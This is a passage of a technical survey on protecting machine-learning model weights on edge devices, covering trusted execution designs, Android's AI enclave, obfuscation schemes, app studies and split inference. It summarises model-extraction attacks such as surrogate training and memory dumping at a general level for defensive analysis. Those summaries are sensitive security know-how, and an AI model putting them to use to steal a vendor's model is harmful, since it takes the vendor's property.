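Encryption doesn't stop anyone from training a surrogate model on the device's answers, and collecting enough of them can be quick. A camera that processes 30 images per second would produce 40,000 answers, the number used in the SEAL experiment, in about 22 minutes.

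An attacker can make a rough copy of a model through queries with little effort, but an exact copy is unrealistic for most edge models. According to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovering the weights of simple classifiers takes around 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, ResNet-50's 25 million weights would take 2.5 billion queries, or more than two and a half years at 30 per second. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* adds that the most precise methods of this kind need high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work on relatively small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the 16-bit image classifiers it studied.

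In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz made a reasonable imitation of a commercial image-analysis service with about $30 worth of queries. Queries to a model on an edge device are free. Nayan and colleagues got the published code for this method, Knockoff Nets, to run, but found that research projects often do worse on real models than their papers report. Hiding the output scores, as discussed for locked networks, makes copying harder. However, *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extracts the model by combining the predicted labels with side-channel measurements, so hiding the scores protects less when the attacker also holds the device.

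## Can the whole computation run inside protected hardware?

Memory encryption keeps plaintext weights off the wires outside a chip, but it doesn't control which software can operate the accelerator. A TEE isolates ordinary programs from the operating system. If the TEE also contains the accelerator, a model can run at close to full speed on plaintext weights that no outside software can read. The vendor then doesn't need to obfuscate the weights, because they never leave the TEE in usable form. Researchers have built such systems on commercial edge chips, and Google is adding a related one to Android.

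### Why early TEEs couldn't hold a model

Arm's TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which runs an operating system such as Android, and a secure world for sensitive code such as key handling. Manufacturers usually fix the division when the device starts. *ASGARD*, a 2025 conference paper by Moon, Kim and colleagues, reports that the secure world typically gets 10 to 32 MB of memory. ResNet-50's 25 MB of weights would fill most of even the upper figure. Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, needs 7.9 GB even at one byte per weight, about 250 times the upper figure.

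Manufacturers also tend to leave the accelerator in the normal world, where the camera and other apps need it, so a model in the secure world has to run on the main processor. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the main processor of a Rockchip board. The accelerator made this step 12.5 times as fast.

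Moving the accelerator into the secure world means moving its driver too. Rockchip's driver and the parts of Linux it depends on total more than 60,000 lines of code, and the secure world runs a different, much smaller operating system. Every line moved there becomes trusted code, where a bug could expose the weights.

Some phone makers switch the whole accelerator and its driver into the secure world, according to *sNPU*, a 2024 paper by Feng, Feng and colleagues. Earlier research systems had other drawbacks. GPUReplay could only repeat computations recorded in advance. SecDeep assigned the accelerator to the secure world permanently, which restricted other apps. StrongBox shared a graphics processor between the worlds, but it required changes to the secure monitor, the chip's most privileged software, which usually belongs to the manufacturer.

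### ASGARD

ASGARD uses a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, has more privileges than the device's main operating system. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, has a small trusted core that prevents even Android from reading the memory of a "protected" virtual machine. Android still manages the device's memory and can take it back from the virtual machine, but the hypervisor erases it first.

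On its own, pKVM left the accelerator under Android's control. Moon and colleagues changed this on the Rockchip RK3588S, a commercial chip with a built-in accelerator, without modifying any Rockchip or Arm proprietary software. An accelerator reads main memory directly, through a circuit called an IOMMU that looks up each address in a table. Whoever writes the table decides which memory the accelerator can reach. ASGARD gives that job to the hypervisor:

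1. As the device starts, before any untrusted software runs, the hypervisor takes ownership of every IOMMU, its tables and the accelerator's reset control.
2. Android starts a protected virtual machine from an image that the model's owner has signed. The virtual machine identifies itself to the owner's server with an attestation key and receives the model over an encrypted connection. It keeps an encrypted copy in the device's storage for later use.
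3. The virtual machine requests the accelerator. The hypervisor gives it sole access to the accelerator's controls and sets the tables so that the accelerator, but no other peripheral, can reach the virtual machine's memory.
4. An app sends an input, such as a photo. The virtual machine runs the model and returns the answer without confidence scores.
5. When the virtual machine gives up the accelerator, or Android reclaims it, the hypervisor resets it to clear any leftover data.

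The trusted core of pKVM had 12,000 lines of code, and ASGARD added about 2,200. Moon and colleagues avoided adding roughly 13,000 more by leaving the IOMMU's power and clock management to Android. This is safe on this chip because the IOMMU and the accelerator share a power supply, so Android can't switch off the IOMMU's access checks while the accelerator is running.

The virtual machine adds far more trusted code than the hypervisor does. It contains a Linux kernel so that Rockchip's driver can run unmodified. Removing unneeded parts shrank the virtual machine's image from 28 MB to 17.4 MB, but the trusted operating systems on two older phones are only 0.2 MB and 1.5 MB. About 5.6 MB of the image is software for running models and controlling the accelerator. Much of that software is closed-source Rockchip code, which the model's owner must trust but cannot inspect.

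Most of ASGARD's delay comes from operations that the accelerator doesn't support. When the accelerator reaches one, it sends an interrupt, a signal for the main processor to take over. The interrupt goes through Android before reaching the virtual machine, and delivering it this way took 3.7 times as long as without protection. Many networks have parallel branches that each contain an unsupported operation, so ASGARD runs the accelerator's part of every branch before handing all the unsupported operations to the processor together. The table shows how this grouping affects the number of exits from the virtual machine and the running time.

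| Model | Exits, default order | Exits, grouped | Added time, default order | Added time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% | No change |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.6% | No change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.5% | −1.4% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.2% | 6.1% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.9% | 3.3% |

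SSD-MobileNetV1 ran faster than its unprotected version, probably because the unprotected one kept the default order. The two Lite Transformer models slowed down most because they finish in a few milliseconds, so a fixed delay is a larger share of their running time. All six networks are small, and the virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, which Android couldn't use while the virtual machine was running. A large language model would need many times that.

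### TZ-LLM

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to run language models in TrustZone. Phones have at most about 24 GB of memory, so permanently reserving 8 GB for one model would be wasteful. TZ-LLM instead expands the secure world's memory when the model runs and shrinks it afterwards.

TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, so Linux first has to move other programs' data out of the way. In a simple version of the system, Llama-3-8B took an extra 11.6 seconds to produce its first token. Setting up the software took 2.3 seconds, freeing memory took up to 4.2, and decryption took 0.9. Most of the remaining time went to reading the model file from storage.

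TZ-LLM avoids much of this delay by loading and decrypting each layer's weights while the accelerator computes earlier layers. This works because a language model always uses its layers in the same order. Afterwards, the system releases memory starting from the last layer. If the phone has memory to spare, the system keeps the early layers for next time, because the accelerator would have nothing to compute while they loaded.

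Wang and colleagues also split the accelerator's driver. The full Linux driver still schedules jobs and manages power, while a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world starts the protected jobs. Before each protected job, the small driver blocks the normal world from the accelerator's controls and waits for any running job to finish. It lets the accelerator reach secure memory only after that, because an attacker's unfinished job could otherwise read the weights. The small driver also checks that Linux hasn't repeated the protected jobs or changed their order.

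The tests used four models with 1.0 to 7.9 GB of weights on a board with 16 GB of memory. Compared with unprotected software that also loads the model from storage, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and the task, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with software that keeps the whole model in memory, the first token took 2.5 to 3.7 times as long for short chat prompts. Most of that extra delay comes from giving the memory back between uses, and keeping more layers loaded reduces it.

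Other apps also slow down, with benchmark scores falling by up to 6.7% while the model reads its prompt. Wang and colleagues considered page-by-page memory protection of the kind pKVM uses, but it slowed other apps by 2% on average and 9.8% at worst for as long as it was switched on. TrustZone's slowdown is temporary, which suits a phone that uses its language model only occasionally.

The 1,000-line driver is only part of TZ-LLM's trusted code. The secure world's operating system adds about 17,000 lines. A bug in llama.cpp, the open-source program that runs the model, or in its encryption library could also expose the weights.

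### sNPU

In ASGARD and TZ-LLM, protected and ordinary models take turns on the accelerator. Feng and colleagues designed sNPU to run both at once, which requires new circuits. The accelerator's on-chip memory holds plaintext weights even if everything outside is encrypted, and programs that share the accelerator may be able to read each other's data there. On graphics processors from several manufacturers, including Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals let one program recover data that another had left in this memory, enough to eavesdrop on someone else's conversation with a language model.

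Saving and clearing the on-chip memory at every switch would prevent this, but it slowed models by about 25% when switches were frequent. sNPU instead adds one bit to each line of on-chip memory to mark it as secure or ordinary, and marks each of the accelerator's cores the same way. A core can read only the lines of its private memory whose mark matches its own. It can write to any line, which replaces the old contents and updates the mark. Messages between cores also carry the mark, so an ordinary core rejects data from a secure one. Because a line holds at least 128 bits, the extra bit increases the memory's size by less than 1%.

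sNPU also replaces the IOMMU with a few registers inside the accelerator that check each transfer once, instead of checking every 64-byte packet. Feng and colleagues tested the design on six networks in an FPGA-based simulation. The IOMMU slowed them by 10% to 20%, depending on its size, while sNPU caused no measurable slowdown. These tests left out the time needed to copy and decrypt the model beforehand, so the result applies only to the isolation.

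The table compares the three designs. Their speeds come from different models and baselines, so they don't show which design is fastest.

| | ASGARD | TZ-LLM | sNPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Commercial Rockchip chip | Commercial Rockchip chip | Modified accelerator, simulated on an FPGA |
| Memory | 512 MB for the virtual machine | Grows to hold up to 7.9 GB of weights | 256 KB on-chip per accelerator tile |
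| Slowdown | −1.4% to 6.1%, with grouping | First token 5.2% to 28.3%, later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% | None measured |
| Main trusted code | Hypervisor of about 14,000 lines and a 17.4 MB virtual machine | Operating system of 17,000 lines, driver of 1,000 lines and llama.cpp | Monitor of 12,854 lines, mostly encryption code |

### What Android's on-device AI seal protects

Google announced Android's on-device AI seal, or AISeal, on 7 October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for assistants that draw on a person's emails, messages and calendar. It runs in a protected virtual machine on pKVM, the hypervisor that ASGARD extends. Databases, models and AI agents can share one vault. An assistant could search the database and summarise the day's schedule there, and only the summary would leave the vault.

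Ang and Jiang describe encrypted storage for the user's personal information, and they write that "personal data remains cryptographically isolated" even if an attacker takes over Android completely. Running models inside the vault depends on "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that runs Google's Gemini Nano model. Google also describes AICore's own safeguards as protection for user data. Most other software can't connect to AICore, and it has no direct internet access. These restrictions keep prompts private but don't stop someone from copying the model.

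The weights could be protected once the model runs inside the protected virtual machine. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* states that the hypervisor keeps a protected virtual machine's assets confidential even if Android is compromised, and those assets should include any weights loaded into it. But anyone who can read the phone's storage could still copy the model file, unless Google also encrypts it and releases the key only to the virtual machine. AISeal therefore protects user data and may later protect weights in use, but a model's owner shouldn't yet rely on it to prevent theft.

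Google's *Android Security* blog reports that the pKVM hypervisor has achieved SESIP Level 5, a demanding security certification, and gives AI that works on "ultra-personalized data" as an example of what it can now support. The certificate covers the hypervisor but not an accelerator connected to it later. *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026) also points out that protected virtual machines require a new programming model, which makes it harder for app developers to port existing AI code.

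### Isolation without memory encryption

A chip can isolate memory without encrypting it, or encrypt it without isolating it, and the difference matters when the attacker holds the device.

| What the attacker tries | Isolation only, as in ASGARD and TZ-LLM | Encrypted external memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Read main memory from a compromised operating system | Blocked | Gets ciphertext, unless the software can also operate the decryption circuit |
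| Tap the memory chip's wires or read its contents directly | Gets plaintext weights | Gets ciphertext |
| Read the accelerator's on-chip memory from another program | Blocked if the system clears or marks that memory | May get plaintext weights |

STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 decrypts weights as they enter the chip but leaves the developer to set up the isolation, so a careless developer could ship a product that belongs in the right-hand column. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that pKVM doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't require memory encryption. Feng and colleagues also exclude them, and recommend combining sNPU with an encrypted-memory design. Google's phrase "cryptographically isolated" doesn't show that AISeal encrypts working memory, because pKVM isolates a running virtual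 machine by controlling access to its memory. A phone's chip might add its own encryption.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture runs sensitive software in isolated "realms" and encrypts their memory. Moon and colleagues expect that ASGARD could run in a realm, which would also protect the model from a compromised secure world. On its own, ASGARD has to trust the secure world, because software there can read the normal world's memory. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that mobile devices didn't yet have this kind of hardware. The Islet software project is already developing ways for Android services to use realms, including attestation and encrypted storage.

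Even without physical access, an attacker who controls the operating system can learn something about an isolated model. In ASGARD, Android handles the accelerator's interrupts, and their timing hints at which operations the model contains. In TZ-LLM, Linux has access to the size of each block of weights and the duration of each protected job. Both teams conclude that this information may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

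All of these designs depend on the chip's maker. sNPU needs a new chip, and ASGARD needs an accelerator with its own IOMMU and a reset that reliably clears it. Moon and colleagues found that the accelerator in Google's Pixel 6 can be reset only through software in the secure world, so porting ASGARD to it would require extra trusted code and might make switching slower. Wang and colleagues checked Qualcomm's open-source driver and concluded that they could split it as they had split Rockchip's, but they tested only the Rockchip version. Their design also needs changes to the secure world's operating system, which usually comes from the device's manufacturer.

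A manufacturer can go further than outside researchers. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, most of whom worked at Huawei, changed the firmware of the company's Ascend 910A, a data-centre accelerator. The modified chip accepts encrypted models and blocks the host computer from accessing its memory while they run. Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B took only 0.028% longer to run with these protections.

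## How well do software-only protections hold?

The main argument for protecting a model in software alone is that a vendor can send new software to cameras it has already sold, but can't add a decryption circuit to them. The designs in the previous section need a suitable accelerator and usually some control over the device's most privileged software, whereas a software scheme needs only the vendor's own app. It can run on chips from many manufacturers, and the vendor can replace it when someone breaks it.

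Some vendors have shipped their models with no protection. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) contacted 12 major vendors whose apps had leaked their models. Five replied, and two of those that shipped plaintext models said they had no practical way to protect them. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely, and the other had found no product that would make its models harder to reuse.

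### Encrypted model files

The simplest scheme encrypts the model file and has the main processor decrypt it. The security guide for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, describes this approach. The developer encrypts the file with a separate tool such as OpenSSL, a common encryption library, because OpenVINO doesn't do encryption itself. The file stays encrypted in storage. When the app needs the model, it decrypts the file into a temporary block of main memory, and OpenVINO reads it from there.

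Decrypting a model takes little time. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. At that rate, decrypting ResNet-50's 25 MB of weights would take about half a second each time the app loads them, without slowing the processing of each image.

Protecting the key is a bigger problem than speed. The guide's sample code takes a password from the user, which doesn't help if the vendor wants to protect the model from that user. The guide also suggests using hardware such as Intel's SGX to protect the decryption secrets and bind them to one device. That would stop someone from decrypting a copied file on another computer, but it wouldn't protect the weights in the temporary block, because OpenVINO needs them there in plaintext.

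A vendor could instead try to hide the key in the software with white-box cryptography, which builds the key into the cipher's code in the hope that even someone who can read all the code won't find it. *Premium Access to Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bringer, Chabanne and Guiga, 2020) reports that researchers had by then broken every academic proposal of this kind. Such protection could also expand the code for AES from less than 1 KB to more than 16 MB.

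Bringer and colleagues keep the key off the device and ask the user for a PIN. They replace a few important parameters of a face-recognition network with random values, pack the real ones into one long number O, and store only

g = O^(1/PIN), so that g^PIN = O.

The phone raises g to the power of whatever PIN the user types. It does this in a finite field, a number system chosen so that every wrong PIN also gives a valid-looking result. A thief therefore has to test the network with each PIN to find the right one. The thief may not need the right PIN, though, because randomising 128 parameters only raised the share of genuine users wrongly rejected from 0.24% to 0.32%, with the system set to accept one impostor in 10,000. The paper then hides weights in an early convolutional layer to widen this gap. A PIN also doesn't protect the network from a paying customer who knows it.

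MMGuard, an academic tool for Android, ties a model to one app. It derives a key from the app's signature, and without that key the model gives wrong answers. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, report that it protected 37 of 43 apps automatically. They also note that its checks run in software on the phone, where an attacker can study or alter them.

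### Renaming and restructuring the model

A second approach leaves the model unencrypted but makes it hard for standard tools to read. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) does this for TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's software for running models on phones. A TFLite file contains each layer's type and weights, and a record of how the layers connect. ModelObfuscator replaces type names such as "Conv2D" with meaningless strings, moves the weights into program code, and disguises the structure. It also adds false shortcuts and extra layers that don't affect the output. It then builds a modified copy of the TFLite library that can run the disguised model.

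On ten models, this disguise resisted the tools then available for reading and attacking TFLite files. But the app has to include the modified library, which does the original arithmetic, so the disguise works only against someone who studies the file without watching the app run. The same research group later showed that its tool was vulnerable to an attacker who watches the app run.

Their answer was DynaMO, which pairs up operations at random and alters the weights so that the changes cancel out when both operations run, as in the earlier example of doubling 0.37 and halving 0.8. According to Huang and colleagues, it reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%. That is an improvement, but the attacker still gets about half of the weights, and the altered ones still work together as a model.

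ModelObfuscator slows models by only about 1%, but the slowdown may be larger on devices with an accelerator. Compilers such as STMicroelectronics' send any operation the accelerator doesn't support to the main processor. They would probably do the same with a layer that ModelObfuscator has renamed "Tozwyu", and the model would then lose much of the accelerator's speed advantage.

### Turning the model into code

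A vendor can also eliminate the model file. CustomDLCoder, from the same group as ModelObfuscator, converts a model into C and C++ code that becomes part of the app. An attacker then has no model file to find, but can reverse-engineer the compiled program. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a decompiler for this purpose, and several others preceded it. In one test, an existing decompiler called BTD reconstructed every function in unprotected compiled networks.

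The natural response is to obfuscate the code too. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, do this with a tool called FLOB, which replaces simple arithmetic with convoluted expressions that give the same result. For whole numbers, for example,

x + y = (x OR y) + (x AND y),

where OR and AND compare the two numbers bit by bit. With x = 5 (0101) and y = 3 (0011), OR gives 0111, or 7, and AND gives 0001, or 1, and the two add up to 8. FLOB makes each part longer, for instance by mixing in an extra number that has no effect on the result.

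These methods of disguising arithmetic don't work directly on floating-point numbers, because their bits are divided into a sign, an exponent and a fraction. FLOB therefore converts each number into a whole number, does the disguised arithmetic and converts the result back. In the prototype, a number that normally takes 64 bits becomes a whole number of 2,240 bits. In 12,500 tests for each network, the outputs were identical to those of the original network.

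After this treatment, BTD could reconstruct only 4.51% of the functions, compared with about 37% for NeuroShield, the best earlier scheme for compiled networks. FLOB was less effective in separate tests on individual expressions. The best of three tools for simplifying disguised arithmetic undid 64.7% of them at FLOB's lightest setting and fewer at heavier settings. Those tools were designed for whole numbers, which most edge accelerators also use, so FLOB's advantage may be smaller on a model with eight-bit weights.

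FLOB also makes networks much slower. Disguising 10% of the floating-point operations made seven networks about 40 times slower on average, and disguising all of them made the networks 62 times slower. The image classifiers that Hu and colleagues compared with earlier tools were among the worst affected, at 97 to 134 times slower. ResNet-18 normally took 16 milliseconds per image on their workstation, so with FLOB it would take at least a second and a half, which is too slow for a camera that processes 30 images per second.

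### A different model on every device

None of these schemes stops one captured device from exposing the rest of the fleet. VeilNN, the defence by Zhang and colleagues described at the start, addresses this by giving every user a different version of the model. It adds units whose effects cancel out, such as two identical units that the next layer multiplies by 0.8 and −0.8, and it splits, merges and inserts layers. It also changes the weights themselves. For device i, the weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ becomes

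W_i = U(Σ + Δ_i)Vᵀ,

where Σ holds the strengths of the patterns that the layer responds to, and Δ_i is a small random change to those strengths. This last step alters the network's behaviour slightly, so an image altered to fool one device is less likely to fool another. It also makes the network less accurate, by 3.3% on average at the recommended settings.

Across five methods of building adversarial examples, 49% of those made on one device failed on the others. In the comparison, adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered images, stopped none of the examples from working on other devices, since every device still had the same network. The failure rate depends on how much the attacker changes the image, and with one method it fell from 57% to 35% as the changes got larger. Training a separate network for each device did worse, with the rate falling from 44% to 30%.

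This kind of variation makes a stolen copy less useful for attacking other devices, but a competitor who takes the model from one camera still gets a working network, about 3% less accurate, to use in its own products. Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone who compares models from several devices could recover the original weights, so they vary the layers as well. Variation also makes distribution harder, because a vendor with 10,000 cameras could no longer send them all the same encrypted file, and app stores normally give every customer the same package.

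### What the processor has to see

All four approaches have the same limit. An ordinary processor needs the weights, or altered weights that do the same job, to produce the right answer. At some point these have to be in memory or in the processor, where anyone who controls the operating system can look for them. Huang and colleagues describe this as an open problem for obfuscation in general, because the hidden parts have to combine into the original function whenever an authorised user runs the model.

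FLOB disguises the arithmetic more thoroughly than the others, but the disguised addition in its worked example still takes in an ordinary floating-point number and returns one. Hu and colleagues expect FLOB to hinder tools that watch a program's memory as it runs, but they didn't test it against any.

Homomorphic encryption could in theory avoid this, because it lets a processor calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Nayan and colleagues consider it far from practical for real applications because of the overhead. It would also suit a standalone device badly, because the answer comes out encrypted. In the usual schemes, the key that decrypts the answer would also decrypt the weights, so the device couldn't safely hold it. A vendor could instead put the secrets that undo an obfuscation in a TEE, but the protection would then no longer be software-only.

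### What surveys of apps found

The best-known evidence on software protection in practice is several years old. Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all. They then tested whether encryption helped, using ordinary analysis tools on phones they controlled. Of the 82 apps they analysed, they got the model to run in 29 and recovered a plaintext model from 18.

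Later papers often repeat the study's own figure of 66% of protected apps, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and that covers only the apps in which the model ran. The result is still bad for the vendors. Most of the apps left the decrypted model in memory after they finished using it, and one loan app gained nothing by encrypting its models twice. The 18 models also appeared in 347 apps, because many developers license the same face-recognition or card-reading software. Breaking one app's protection could expose the models in many others.

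Nayan and colleagues repeated the first part of the study on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. Of the models they found, they extracted 48.81% as plaintext, or 33.83% when they counted identical models once. These are shares of models, not apps, so they aren't directly comparable with the 41%. But the share they could extract rose between 2020 and 2023, even though more defences were available.

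In the second part, Nayan and colleagues picked ten encrypted models at random and didn't recover a complete, usable copy of any. Some of the apps blocked the analysis tools. Others never ran the model, or required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before running it. This is weaker evidence for encryption than it seems, because a thief with the right account or phone number could meet that last requirement.

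The 2024 study also checked whether published defences work as described. All seven app-level defences it tried did, including MMGuard and Samsung's Knox, and six of the seven came from industry. Defences that rely on special hardware did much worse, often because their code was unavailable or the hardware was obsolete. This supports the claim that software protection is easier to deploy, but a defence that works as described may still fail to stop an attacker.

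Newer tests suggest that attackers' tools have improved. According to *NeuroDeX*, a tool called DeMistify automatically extracts models from apps and got 82.73% of the models to run. In 2025, Huang and other colleagues published THEMIS, a tool for adding watermarks to models that have already shipped. It first had to rebuild each model in an editable form, and it marked the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps, or 81%. It failed on apps that resisted repackaging or decrypted their models in unfamiliar ways, so protection sometimes stopped it. Neither figure measures how common unprotected models are, because the apps may not have been typical.

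### What the schemes achieve and what they cost

Encrypting a model file stops people who only download an app and unpack it. Nayan and colleagues call even traditional encryption "highly effective" against large-scale extraction, and their failure with the ten models shows why. An attacker has to work on each app to get its model out of memory, then find out what inputs the model expects and what its outputs mean. Obfuscation adds to that work.

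Whether software protection is enough depends on what the model is worth. Sun and colleagues found that one company charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use of its face-recognition software. A competitor could pay an engineer for several weeks to extract the model and still save money. Someone who only wants a free copy of a photo filter would probably give up much sooner.

Software can also hinder an attacker who trains a copy of the model on its answers, which weight encryption doesn't prevent. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers to inputs unlike those the model was built for, and its developers used it to cut the accuracy of an attacker's copy to 14.3%. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the method on standard research models, where the protected model lost less than 1% accuracy, but they couldn't load models taken from real apps. The method has to check every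 input, and an attacker who chooses realistic ones may avoid triggering it. An attacker who controls the device may also be able to bypass the check.

The table shows what the main schemes cost.

| Scheme | Time | Size, memory or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file (AES) | 0.02 seconds per MB at loading, on a Pixel 6 | Accuracy unchanged |
| MMGuard | Starting the model takes 50% to 69% longer, or 449 milliseconds on average | Works only with supported models and operations |
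| ModelObfuscator | About 1% slower | About 20% more working memory, and an app 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger |
| DynaMO | Small | 28.1% more working memory |
| FLOB | About 40 times slower with 10% of operations disguised, 62 times with all | Answers unchanged, moderate growth in memory and program size |
| VeilNN | Extra units and layers to compute | Accuracy 3.3% lower on average |

The software schemes that need less computation mostly hide the model while it is stored. FLOB also hides the arithmetic, which takes far more computation. Hu and colleagues suggest using fewer bits for each number, since many networks tolerate small errors. That would probably help, but the gap in speed between FLOB and hardware encryption is very large. GuardNN's hardware prototype encrypted all weights and activations with a slowdown of about 3%, although it protected them only outside the chip.

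A vendor can replace a broken obfuscation scheme with a software update within days, whereas a flaw in a chip may be permanent. But like revoking a key, the update doesn't protect weights the attacker already has, which may remain useful for years if the vendor doesn't retrain the model.

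## Can a trusted processor hide the weights from the accelerator it uses?

Many edge devices have a TEE that can protect a small program but leaves the accelerator outside. ASGARD and TZ-LLM move the accelerator into the TEE, but a vendor that can't do this can use split inference instead. The untrusted accelerator does the heavy arithmetic on weights that are obfuscated to hide them from whoever controls it. The TEE does the light steps and keeps the secrets needed to undo the obfuscation.

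The split is for speed. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report in *No Privacy Left Outside* that running a whole network inside a TEE can be up to 50 times slower. Accelerators with their own TEEs avoid this slowdown, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature versions are largely confined to recent NVIDIA server chips. Split inference is meant for devices without such accelerators. Researchers have studied it more than any other combination of hardware and software protection, and most of the fast schemes have since been broken.

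### Masking a multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying a layer's input X by its weights W. Before the model runs, the TEE turns W into an obfuscated version O(W) and gives it to the accelerator. The accelerator returns X·O(W), and the TEE uses its secrets to recover XW. The TEE then does the steps that need little computation, such as ReLU, and sends the result to the accelerator as the next layer's input.

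Suppose the input is X = [1 2] and the weights are

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]],

where each inner bracket is a row. The correct answer is XW = [7 10]. The TEE swaps the two columns of W and multiplies the new first column by 5 and the new second column by 2, which gives

O(W) = [[10, 2], [20, 6]].

The accelerator computes X·O(W) = [50 14]. The TEE divides 50 by 5 and 14 by 2 to get [10 7], then swaps the two numbers back to get [7 10]. The accelerator never receives the original weights.

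The saving grows with the size of the layer. BERT-base, a widely used language model, has many layers with 768 × 768 weights. Multiplying one token's data by the weights of such a layer takes 589,824 multiplications, while undoing the swap and the scaling takes 768 divisions and some copying.

Swapping and scaling hide much less than a fully random mask would. Suppose the TEE adds a random number to every weight, using the mask R = [[9, −4], [−6, 5]]. The accelerator then gets W + R = [[10, −2], [−3, 9]] and returns [4 16]. The TEE subtracts XR, which is [−3 6], to recover the answer, [7 10]. But computing XR takes exactly as many multiplications as computing XW, so the TEE saves no work by using the accelerator.

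The TEE can't avoid this by computing XR in advance, because it doesn't know X until the user supplies an input. Hiding the input is easier. While the device is idle, the TEE can choose a random M = [2 5] and compute MW = [17 24]. When the real input arrives, it sends the accelerator X + M = [3 7], gets back [24 34] and subtracts [17 24] to obtain [7 10]. The TEE should use each M only once. Slalom, the 2019 system that pioneered split inference, used this method to protect the user's data, but it left the weights visible to the accelerator, so it doesn't prevent theft of the model. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), the later system ShadowNet both transforms the weights and masks inputs with a one-time pad.

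Schemes that protect weights therefore use structured masks, which look complicated to the accelerator but take the TEE little computation to undo. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found only four kinds of mask across seven published schemes. They timed a TEE undoing each kind for a 768 × 768 layer and an input of 768 tokens.

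| Mask | What the accelerator gets | How the TEE undoes it | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | W + S, where S is zero almost everywhere | Multiplies X by the few nonzero entries and subtracts | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only a few columns | Multiplies X by A, then by Bᵀ, and subtracts | 3.1 ms with one column, 9.5 ms with four |
| Permutation | W with its columns reordered | Puts the outputs back in order | 4.1 ms |
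| Scaling | W with each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each output by that number | 0.9 ms |

The graphics processor took about 0.25 milliseconds to do the multiplication the TEE had handed over, which was less time than even the fastest correction took. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a production system should be faster, but the figures still show that a TEE has little time for extra arithmetic.

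### Shielding part of the model

The earliest schemes for protecting weights shielded only part of the network instead of using masks. DarkneTZ, published in 2020, runs the layers closest to the output inside the TEE and leaves the rest in plaintext. Other systems shield the first layers, randomly chosen layers in the middle, or the largest weights. They all assume that an attacker can learn little more from the exposed part than from the device's answers.

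Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023. They sorted ten published schemes into five groups and attacked one from each. Their simulated attacker had the exposed part of the protected model, a public base model similar to the one the vendor had started from, and answers to a number of queries less than 1% of the size of the training data. The device returned only the predicted label for each query, as did all 24 popular Android apps they checked.

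The baseline was a model that ran entirely inside the TEE. The thief's copies of the partly shielded models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the copy of the baseline, and the copy of an unprotected model was 4.24 times as accurate, so the shielding removed only a small part of the thief's advantage. In guessing whether a particular record had been in the training data, the thief was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate against the partly shielded models as against the baseline, and 1.36 times as accurate against an unprotected model.

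DarkneTZ and similar systems failed because fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so no small group of layers holds all of the private information. An attacker can use the public base model to fill in much of what the TEE hides. As with partly encrypted models, the attacker can keep the exposed layers and retrain the rest.

Shielding more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that the amount needed to reach a given level of security differed a lot between models and datasets. A vendor would have to run the attacks on every new model to find out how much to shield.

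With TEESlice, the vendor starts from a public model instead of training a private one and then deciding what to hide. The vendor freezes the public model as a backbone and attaches small private pieces called slices, and only the slices learn from the private data. The accelerator runs the backbone, which anyone could have downloaded, and the TEE runs the slices. Training starts with large slices and then shrinks them as far as possible without losing too much accuracy.

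In tests, stealing a TEESlice model was about as hard as stealing one that ran entirely inside the TEE, and the accuracy didn't change. Zhang and colleagues report less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier ways of splitting a network. TEESlice is the most convincing of the partial schemes because the weights it exposes are already public. But the vendor has to train the model this way from the start, so TEESlice can't protect an existing model without retraining. It also can't help a vendor that trained its whole network from scratch, because that network has no public part to expose.

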